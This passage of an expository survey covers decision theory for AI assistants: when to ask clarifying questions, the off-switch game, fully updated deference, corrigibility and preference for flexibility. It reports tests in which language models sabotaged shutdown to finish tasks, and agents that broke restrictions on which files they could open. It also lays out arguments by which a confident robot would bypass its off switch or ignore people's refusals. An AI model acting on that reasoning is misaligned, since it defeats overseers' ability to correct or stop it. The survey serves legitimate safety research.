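| Same prompting, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Shown the right answer and told to rephrase it | 0 | 0.62 |

The word budget is how much the user is willing to read and write before messages incur a penalty. On this model, REVOIR scored about the same as ordinary prompting with half as many questions. Taking the best of 20 samples scored slightly higher than REVOIR but used much more computation. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than all the prompted versions, which rarely asked anything. GPT-5.4-mini generally asked fewer questions when made to reason for longer.

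When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR on the small model reached 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections. The version designed to reduce uncertainty reached 0.58 but needed 6.9. REVOIR was the only method that required less input from the user once corrections were possible. Answering first and relying on corrections makes sense when the user can easily reject an answer, but deleting files to see whether she objects would be a poor way to find out which ones she wants deleted.

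In a second experiment, the assistant planned cooking tasks for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. When it also saw examples of other people's preferences, it satisfied 56% of preferences for people not in the examples, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask. Part of that improvement came from the examples, so it doesn't show how much choosing questions well helped.

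No real users took part in either conversation. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grader about answer quality in 41 of 57. This agreement is reasonable, but score differences of one or two hundredths are weak evidence.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested much the same rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Their assistant matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the assistant scored 5.01 with 0.05 points deducted per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But with 0.20 points deducted per question, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0.

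If an assistant has accurate beliefs and asks only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the drawbacks, it will do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. So unless the negative score was bad luck, the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the diseases accounted for most of the points.

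Both methods also evaluate one question at a time. The person with a job offer in another city would gain nothing by learning only whether she'd like the work or only whether she'd like the city, though learning both was worth 1 point to her. An assistant using either method would therefore ask about neither. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that looking only one step ahead is a limitation.

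*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how often assistants ask without such a method. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then the answer could no longer improve the earlier actions, and it might have come too late to undo them.

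An assistant could achieve a high question rate by asking about everything, so a high rate isn't good in itself. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes tests in which half the tasks lack details, such as the colour of an item to buy, and scores the assistant on whether it can tell which tasks those are.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when different parts of an instruction are missing or ambiguous. The study covered 20,160 runs, using five models in four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear, such as which files the agent could open, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the restriction fell by 73.0 points.

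The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of replies by replacing each run that included a question with the average result for the same task with full instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the violations in place, so the agents that broke a rule must seldom have asked anything. An agent that can't finish without more information has an obvious reason to ask, but one that can finish may never consider that its user also cares about how it does the task. Calculating the value of a question won't help if the user's true objective isn't among those the agent considers.

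### Reflecting

Sometimes an agent can learn more about what it wants just by thinking. London and Mohseni study an agent that has described its options too coarsely. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and think they can only divide it or fight over it. On reflection, they notice that they can divide it in different ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about.

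Formally, the agent splits an act A into two finer acts, "A in way 1" and "A in way 2". Before reflecting, it doesn't know what these will turn out to be worth. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values it will give them after reflection, and let q be the probability it will then give to way 1, assuming that it does A. London and Mohseni's *refinement reflection principle* requires its present valuation to match what it expects to think later:

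U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

An agent that expected to like A more after thinking about it should already value it more now.

By the theorem, if A is currently the best act and the agent thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, then free reflection *strictly* raises its expected utility. This is because the agent gets a weighted average of two numbers before reflecting and can choose the higher one afterwards. The higher number exceeds the average whenever the two numbers differ and both weights are positive.

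Suppose the landowner has thought about whether to build but not where, and building is worth 2 to her on average. She expects reflection to show that one of two sites is worth 5 and the other −1, but she doesn't yet know which is which. If she picks a site without reflecting, she is equally likely to end up with either, so building is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, as the principle requires. If she reflects first, she can choose the better site and get 5.

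This gain of 3 depends on her being able to choose the site. If the council will pick one by lot, she still faces an average of 2 after reflecting, so reflection gains her nothing. More generally, if the agent can't choose between the finer acts, reflection can only change its view of A as a whole. Good's theorem then guarantees only that reflecting won't hurt.

The gain from reflection also depends on how good the choice would be without it. If her architect has a 90% chance of picking the better site anyway, building without reflection is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4, and reflection adds only 0.6. If the architect is certain to pick the better site, reflection adds nothing. The theorem excludes that case by assuming that both finer acts have positive probability, but it sets no lower limit on the gain, which could be too small to justify even brief reflection.

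Cyert and DeGroot's shopper has a fixed set of options, so learning about her tastes helps her only if it might change her choice. London and Mohseni's agent gains new options, which is why their theorem guarantees a strict improvement and Good's doesn't. But this kind of reflection arguably isn't learning about values. The baker presumably always wanted the rind, and only failed to notice that dividing the orange could mean getting all the rind. The proof also holds for someone who knows what she wants but has overlooked an option, so the theorem supports thinking harder about one's options at least as much as thinking harder about one's values.

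Finding new options can still help an agent that is unsure of its objective. The landowner might realise that she could build in an old quarry, out of sight of the valley, and that this might be better for both income and wilderness than anything she had considered. She could then choose it without deciding how to compare the two on a common scale. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of resolving a dilemma in this way if the agent's beliefs allow for such an option, but they don't show that the chance is large.

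They also argue that reflection can help where other people's reactions would make information harmful. When two people bargain over something with several parts, both expect to gain from working out which parts they care about, as long as their priorities might differ. In the extreme case of the orange, each gets twice what an even split would give them. Another result covers games in which one player's gain is initially the other's loss. It concerns the players' combined payoff in the stable outcome that is best for them jointly, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who reflects will be better off.

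If reflection carried no penalty and each new distinction was expected to bring some improvement, the agent would never have a reason to stop thinking and act. London and Mohseni therefore also consider a fixed penalty for each round of reflection. If each round is expected to help less than the one before, the agent should continue until the next round's expected gain falls below the penalty. If the first round's expected gain is already below it, the agent shouldn't start.

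This rule can make an agent stop too early when gains don't shrink steadily. Suppose each round of thinking subtracts 0.3 from her payoff, and the person with the job offer needs one round to work out whether she would enjoy the work and another to work out whether she would enjoy the city. The first round gains her nothing by itself, so she wouldn't begin if she followed the rule. But the two rounds together gain her 1 and subtract at most 0.6, so she should begin.

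## When should the agent keep a channel open through which others can correct it?

Suppose only an adviser can tell the landowner whether she cares more about income or about the valley, and he will tell her before the second period. If she can clear her buildings at no cost, her best plan is worth 4 points with the adviser and 2 without him, so he is worth 2 points. If the buildings are permanent, her best plan with him is to wait for his answer, which is worth 3 points. Her best plan without him is still worth 2, so he is worth 1 point.

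The adviser is a *feedback channel*, which is any source from which an agent can learn about its objective or be corrected. If he charges half a point, the landowner should keep him on in both cases. Someone certain that building was worth 1 a period would build whatever he said, so she would dismiss him to save even the smallest fee. When the landowner can clear her buildings, her uncertainty doesn't affect whether she builds now, but it does affect whether she should keep the adviser.

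Dismissing him does harm only if she can't get him back in time. If she could rehire him at no cost just before the second period, she would lose nothing by dismissing him now. Keeping him is also worth nothing to her if his answer would come too late to use. For example, if the buildings were permanent and her credence in income were 0.8, she should build at once rather than wait for his answer.

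The adviser gives the landowner information and leaves the choice to her. People who supervise a machine usually also want to be able to stop it.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asks when a machine would let them. A robot is trying to do well by a person and has an action in mind, but doesn't know how much she would gain from it. Call her gain U, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot moves first and has three options:

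- It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. She then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The person knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot. Waiting for her answer costs nothing.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is how much better it expects to do by deferring than by taking the better of its other two options:

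Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

A rational person allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem says that with such a person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might help her and might harm her. In that case

Δ = min{Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

The first quantity is how much better deferring is than switching off, which equals the benefit of the good actions she allows. The second is how much better deferring is than acting at once, which equals the harm she prevents by stopping bad actions. The smaller of the two is how much better deferring is than the robot's next best option.

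If a robot had to decide for the landowner whether to build for one period, acting would be worth 1 and deferring would be worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, so Δ would be 2, which is also the EVPI for one period. The two are equal because the robot learns from a rational person's answer whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to Good's for this reason.

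Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

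Rob's uncertainty gives him a reason to ask Alice only because her answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If lightning might strike Rob while he waits, waiting yields some fraction of E[U], the expected value of acting, and this is never more than he would get from the better of acting and switching off. A robot that saw its owner as a random hazard like this would have no reason to leave its off switch working.

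A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from a person's answer. It does as well by taking the better of its other options as by deferring to a rational person, and it does worse by deferring to someone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if communicating lowers utility at all, a robot that is certain of U never defers, even to a rational person.

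### People who make mistakes

Real people do make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer her a big red off switch. To cover such cases, they assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their second theorem then says that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

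Here σ² measures how unsure the robot is. π′(U) is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value to her, so its average measures how closely her answers follow her interests. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action it thought good or by allowing one it thought bad. The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is the average loss her overruling would cause if she did it at random.

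Suppose that booking a hotel is worth 10 on average and that Alice approves if its true value plus a random error is above zero. The formula then gives these results:

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Standard deviation of Alice's error | σ² × E[π′(U)] | \|μ\| × Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 12 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

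Alice's errors barely matter to the robot that is very unsure of her tastes. The more confident robot should ask her before booking when she never errs, but should book without asking when she errs as in the last row. If the booking were worth 0 on average, the second term would be zero, and the robot should defer to anyone whose answers were better than chance.

Although Δ rises with σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots become less useful when designers make them as unsure as possible. They calculated how well a robot serves a person after receiving one imperfect clue about her tastes, and it did best when it was exactly as unsure as the clue warranted. More doubt strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

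Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption of a normal distribution and allowed any pattern of mistakes. They showed that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for the person
- g, the average gain if it is good
- h, the average harm if it is bad
- r₊, the probability that she answers correctly if it is good
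- r₋, the probability that she answers correctly if it is bad

Deferring is worth p × r₊ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × h. (Their theorem as printed has r₋ in place of 1 − r₋, but the proof has it right.) Acting at once is better than deferring if

p × (1 − r₊) × g > (1 − p) × r₋ × h

The left side is what she would lose by stopping good actions, and the right side is the harm she would prevent by stopping bad ones. The toddler does badly on both, because she might well press the button on a safe drive and couldn't recognise a dangerous one.

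Wängberg and colleagues model a person who errs as someone who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is unrealistic. It is unrealistic as psychology, but the formula doesn't depend on it, because the person has only two options and any mistake means picking the worse one, whatever the reason.

### What each side knows

The original game doesn't explain where the robot's initial beliefs about U come from. Benavoli and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which the person compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and tells the robot which she prefers. The robot estimates her utility function from these comparisons and then acts, does nothing or defers. Game theorists call this a *signalling game*, a kind of Bayesian game in which one player has private information and sends a message about it to the other.

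These results agree with the earlier ones. If the robot is unsure of a person's utility function and she is rational, it should always defer to her. If it is sure of her utility function and she errs, it should never defer. If it is unsure and she errs, whether it should defer depends on how unsure it is and how badly she errs.

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot saw 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility function never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty, using approximations of varying accuracy, all deferred in some simulations and made similar decisions. So a rough measure of uncertainty seems enough to produce deference, although the simulated people fitted the robots' model of them, and real people may not.

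For example, someone may seem to err when she hasn't. In their later work on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues consider a person choosing between two options that she can't compare. She may pick at random, and pick differently the next time. A robot that assumes she can rank all the options will take this for a mistake, and so have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to tell the robot when they can't compare the options.

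The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

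| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, her best policy is to approve if she has version 2.0 and refuse if she has 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about code for 2.0. That is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and they share an objective.

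The assistant could solve this problem by telling her which version the code was for. She would then approve exactly when that version matched her computer, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average, and the assistant could always defer to her. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, or can learn it from the other, that side can make the decision alone.

Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a limited message made the assistant defer *less* often under the best joint plan. Better information or communication never lowered the pair's expected payoff, so how often an assistant defers is a poor guide to how well it serves someone whose objective it shares. It may be a better guide to safety if the assistant's objective could be wrong, but the game they studied leaves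 out that possibility.

Both versions of the game end after one decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that *The Off-Switch Game* has the same limit. Over many decisions, a robot could learn how reliable a person's answers are, and the person could learn how far to trust the robot's proposals.

### Deferring is not the same as learning

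In Neth's second hotel example, the incentive to defer is small and could easily be removed. Rob now thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so he is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more.

Suppose that each answer has a probability ε of being misleading, because Rob mishears her, for instance, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth

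0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε is more than about 1.2%, and Wängberg and colleagues' inequality gives the same threshold. In the first hotel example, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Rob should ask unless more than 31% of answers are misleading. For any error rate above zero, Rob should book without asking if he is confident enough.

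Good's theorem covers an agent that hears the answer and then decides for itself, so Neth's example doesn't contradict it. If Rob defers, he does what Alice says and can't book after she refuses. If 2% of answers are misleading, a booking she has refused is still worth about 2.8 to her on average, so Rob would make it if he were deciding for himself. Hearing her answer and then deciding is therefore worth 40, the same as not asking, and deferring is worth slightly less.

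So a robot that is free to ignore a person's answer has no reason to avoid asking, but that doesn't guarantee that the person can stop it. The robot may listen and then carry on, even if it satisfies all of Good's assumptions. If it violates them, it might not even want to listen.

Neth's threshold of 1.2% depends on the assumption that Alice is as likely to give the wrong answer about a hotel she would hate as about one she barely minds. Suppose instead that she answers at random when the hotel is worth between −5 and 5 to her, and otherwise answers correctly. She is then wrong 5% of the time, about four times the threshold, but each mistake loses her only 2.5 on average. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.05 × 2.5 = 40.375, so Rob should still ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. This is plausible when mistakes come from hesitation,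 but not when they come from a bad phone line or a lie.

If Rob has good reason to be confident and Alice's answers are unreliable, he may be right not to ask, since she does better on average when he goes ahead. Neth accepts this, provided that Rob's initial credences are reasonable. But designers make the robot unsure so that they don't have to specify a person's objective correctly in advance. If the robot defers only when its initial credences are suitable, they have to specify those credences correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

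The danger is greatest when the action is irreversible. Neth borrows Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident that people would accept this, and slightly doubts that it would understand their answer, it may go ahead without asking.

### When nothing is left to learn

So far, the robot could learn about the person's objective only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

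Suppose a robot decides for one period whether to build in the valley, and the landowner answers its questions correctly 90% of the time. Acting at once is worth 1, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.5. She has also kept a lifetime of letters, and the robot believes it would learn which objective is hers by reading them. Reading them and then acting is worth 3. Once it has read them, it has no reason to defer, because her mistakes could only make the result worse. If she wanted to switch it off and decide for herself before it had finished reading, it would expect 2.5 if it let her and 3 if it didn't.

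This is the problem of *fully updated deference*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against assistance games. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. According to the argument, uncertainty may give an AI system a reason to learn from people, but not a lasting reason to let them switch it off. Once it has learned all it can, it will act on the average of the objectives it still considers possible. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to stop people from switching it off before then.

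If the letters do settle the question, the landowner has no reason to complain, because the robot does what she wants more reliably than she could herself, much as the car gets the toddler to preschool. But suppose she writes about money in every letter only because bills are urgent, and the robot takes this as proof that she cares more about income. It will then build regardless of which objective is hers. Building is worth 1 on average, less than the 3 the robot expects and the 2.5 it would have achieved by deferring. If she objects, the robot will treat her objection as one of her occasional mistakes.

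Russell's main reply is that a well-designed system should never be certain of something false. If the letters left the robot 99% sure that she cared more about income, one refusal would lower its credence to about 92%, a second to 55%, and a third to about 12%, at which point the robot would stop. In his view, an AI system could become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If they excluded the true objective but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

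The calculation about refusals assumes that each is independent evidence. If the robot thinks the landowner is confused or says no out of habit, it learns little from her third refusal that it didn't learn from her first. The 99.9% figure also requires the two objectives to match closely on every outcome the system could bring about. An objective that matches hers on familiar outcomes might still favour something terrible that nobody has considered.

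Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop investigating, while still uncertain, when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it. It will then act on an average over the objectives it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write down. People would never need to switch off a system with a perfect rule, but a system with a slightly faulty one wouldn't let them correct the fault, because it would judge the correction by the same rule.

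Russell also points out that "keep observing" is an action. The reasoning of the off-switch game implies that the system would propose observing and let people refuse, unless it was sure that observing was harmless. This reply depends on the theorem that assumes the person is rational. A robot that thinks people sometimes refuse by mistake may prefer to keep observing without permission.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the dispute depends on whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people's objectives that people couldn't correct. Defenders of assistance games can therefore attribute the problem to bad initial credences or a bad learning method, and say that deference is no longer needed once both are sound. Critics accept much of this but reply that the hard part is getting both right, and that they had hoped deference would protect people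 if designers failed to do so.

Inferring what someone wants from her behaviour seems hard. Someone who eats cake every evening may love cake, or may want to lose weight and keep giving in. Her behaviour is the same either way, so watching her for longer won't tell a robot which is true unless the robot assumes something about how people fail to do what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this problem in discussing the conditions for the deference result: the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and the robot must regard people's interventions as reasonably rational evidence about its objective. It also cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with the wrong prior about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance.

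An agent that averages over its possible objectives has a reason to keep a channel open only while it expects to hear something that will improve a later decision. This depends on its beliefs about the channel. The agent can lose the incentive because it has learned everything a person could tell it, or because it wrongly believes it has, and it can't tell which of these has happened.

### Giving deference a priority of its own

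Some researchers prefer not to rely on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an AI system several utility functions in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, keeping the off switch available to them comes second, and the ordinary task comes last. Benavoli and colleagues' later paper similarly ranks an instruction to shut down above everything else, so no benefit to the task could justify ignoring it. These systems have a reason to keep the channel open even when they expect to learn nothing from it.

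There is some evidence that AI systems need such a rule. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they started the next one. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so they could finish. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and usually takes precedence, than when it came from the user. The tests don't show whether uncertainty about objectives would have helped, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of such models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility.

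Under a strict rule, the robot loses whatever it could have gained by acting alone. The file-deleting assistant would lose 0.75 points by always asking, and the car would have to stop whenever the toddler told it to. Whether the rule is worth this loss depends on how far the designers trust the robot's learning. If the robot that manages the valley always defers, it achieves 2.5. If it reads the letters and acts on them, it achieves 3 if it interprets them correctly and 1 if it takes every mention of money as proof that income matters. Its designers should let it act on the letters only if they are more than 75% confident that it will read them correctly. The robot can't make this calculation for them, because it would be confident in its reading even if it had misread the letters.

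## When does a commitment cost more because the agent may want something else later?

A *commitment* is an act that fixes or restricts what an agent can choose later. Designers commit a robot when they make it defer in every case, and people commit themselves when they sign a contract, adopt a rule or do something that will change what they want. Pouring concrete over a meadow removes options physically, but a commitment can also rule out options that remain physically possible.

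Suppose the landowner can clear her buildings at no cost and will learn her true objective before the second period. A developer offers her a bonus for signing a contract now to build in the second period. If she doesn't sign, she will build only if she learns that income matters, so her expected value for that period is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If she signs, she has to build regardless of what she learns, so her expected value before the bonus is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. She should therefore sign only for a bonus above 2. Someone certain that building was worth 1 a period would build in the second period anyway, and so would sign for any bonus.

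Those 2 points equal the quasi-option value of waiting when her buildings are permanent, because the contract, like a permanent building, would stop her from acting on the news. She loses less by committing when the news is less reliable. If she expected only the opinion of the friend who is sometimes wrong, keeping the choice open would be worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5) = 1.25, and she should sign for any bonus above 0.25.

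A contract also restricts her less if she can pay to leave it. With an exit penalty of k, signing costs her 0.4 × k on average, as long as k is below 5. A penalty of 1 costs her 0.4, while a penalty of 5 or more has the same effect as a ban on leaving. The developer may want certainty because he has to order materials early. If certainty is worth more than 2 to him, some bonus leaves them both better off. If it is worth less, they should leave the matter open or agree on a small penalty.

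### Choosing between menus

Economists analyse such choices by treating the present decision as a choice of *menu*, meaning a set of options from which the agent will choose later. By signing, the landowner swaps the menu {build, leave wild} for the menu {build}. Tjalling Koopmans took up the subject in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper of 1962 that he published in 1964. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave it a formal theory. He considered an agent who ranks menus in a way that satisfies three conditions:

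1. The ranking covers every pair of menus and is consistent, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.
2. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
3. If adding some options to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

Kreps proved that such an agent acts as though she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each menu x at

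V(x) = Σₛ max_{b in x} U(b, s)

Here s is one of her possible future tastes, and U(b, s) is the value of option b under taste s, weighted by the probability of that taste. She takes the best option on the menu for each taste and adds up these weighted values.

Suppose the traveller who is equally likely to want to hike or to swim can pay a travel agent today to hold places for her, and will know which she wants before she leaves.

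| Menu | If she wants to hike | If she wants to swim | Value to her | Value to someone certain of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Coast | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Lake | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mountains or lake | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Mountains or coast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

If both travellers had to pick a single holiday today, both would pick the lake, so an observer couldn't tell which of them was unsure. Their choices between menus would reveal this. The unsure traveller would give up as much as 4 points to keep both the mountains and the coast available instead of the lake, whereas the other traveller would rather have the lake. Someone who knows what she will want later values a menu only for its best item, so she can never strictly prefer "mountains or coast" to both the mountains alone and the coast alone. Adding the lake to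 that menu gains the unsure traveller nothing, even though the lake is the best single booking.

Preferring larger menus doesn't prove that someone is unsure of her tastes. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* proves essentially the same theorem for an agent whose tastes are settled but whose options may disappear. For example, a hiker who is sure she prefers the mountains might also reserve a place on the coast in case snow closes the trails. We can infer uncertain tastes from her choice of menu only if we know that she isn't worried about snow.

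Kreps's theorem also doesn't determine which tastes the agent thinks possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), give the example of an agent who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Suppose the options are tea, coffee and juice. She might have three possible tastes, each with a score of 2 for a different drink and 1 for the other two. Or her three possible tastes might rank the drinks tea, juice, coffee; coffee, tea, juice; and juice, coffee, tea, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 in each ranking. Both explanations fit her ranking of ordinary menus.

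| Menu | One favourite, the rest tied | No ties |
|---|---|---|
| Any one drink | 4 | 3 |
| Any two drinks | 5 | 5 |
| All three drinks | 6 | 6 |
| Tea, or a coin toss between coffee and juice | 5 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a coin toss between tea and coffee | 5 | 5 |

The two explanations predict different choices only when the menus include gambles. If the agent would pay to add the toss between tea and coffee, the explanation with ties is wrong. More generally, Dekel and colleagues show that if each possible later taste ranks gambles by expected utility, the agent's choices between menus of gambles identify the set of tastes she thinks possible. Dekel, Lipman, Rustichini and Todd Sarver later had to replace two of the original paper's axioms with stronger ones, because the axioms did not guarantee two of its three representations.

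Dekel and colleagues also drop the condition that a larger menu is never worse. They can then identify which tastes the agent wants to be able to act on and which she wants to stop herself from acting on.

The traveller's choice of menu can't identify how likely she thinks each taste is. Halving a taste's probability and doubling its utilities leaves the value of every menu unchanged, which is the problem of the common scale again. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, avoids this by letting the choice of menu depend on observable events. David Ahn and Todd Sarver instead combine the choice of menu with the agent's later choice from it. If the traveller holds both places and ends up in the mountains half the time, the chance that she wants to hike is presumably a half. They also show how to detect an agent who overlooks some of her future tastes, and who would therefore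 sign the developer's contract for too low a price.

### Reasons to bind oneself

On Kreps's conditions, nobody would ever pay to have fewer options. People do pay for this, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain one reason. In the morning, someone would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. They value a menu A at

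U(A) = max_{x in A} [u(x) + v(x)] − max_{y in A} v(y)

where u scores the meals as she would rank them if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. She pays for self-control whenever she eats something less tempting than the most tempting meal on offer.

Suppose u is 5 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger. With both on the menu, she eats the vegetarian dish, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the hamburger takes away 2, so the menu is worth only 3. Lunch at a vegetarian restaurant is worth 5, so she should give up as much as 2 points to book one. If the hamburger's temptation, v, rose to 4, she would eat it, the menu would be worth 2, and the booking would be worth 3 to her.

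In this model she knows exactly what will tempt her. One of its axioms, *Set Betweenness*, requires that merging two menus produce one no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2008) argue that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. In an example from their 2001 paper, a woman doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty. If she keeps a healthy snack and a sweet one in the house, she suffers only if the sweet craving comes, and the same goes for a healthy snack and a salty one. If she keeps all three, she suffers whichever craving comes, so the merged menu is worse than either pair. Her uncertainty about what she will want later is therefore a reason to have fewer options.

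An agent may also have reason to commit because of how other people will react. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller now knows that a higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth to him, so she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Promises work similarly. The developer will order his materials only if he believes that the landowner will build, and he has more reason to believe it if she would lose by changing her mind.

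The landowner's uncertainty determines how much he risks by making such promises, but the promises still have benefits. Schelling's buyer faces the same trade-off if he isn't sure how much he wants the house. If he makes the bet and then discovers that the house is worth $30,000 to him, he may lose it to another bidder who offers $26,000.

An agent may also fear that her judgment will get worse. Suppose the landowner will learn nothing before the second period, but a persuasive stranger will talk her into building with probability 0.6 or into leaving the valley wild with probability 0.4, whichever objective is truly hers. Keeping her choice open is then worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Committing to build is worth 1, so she should sign the contract even without a bonus.

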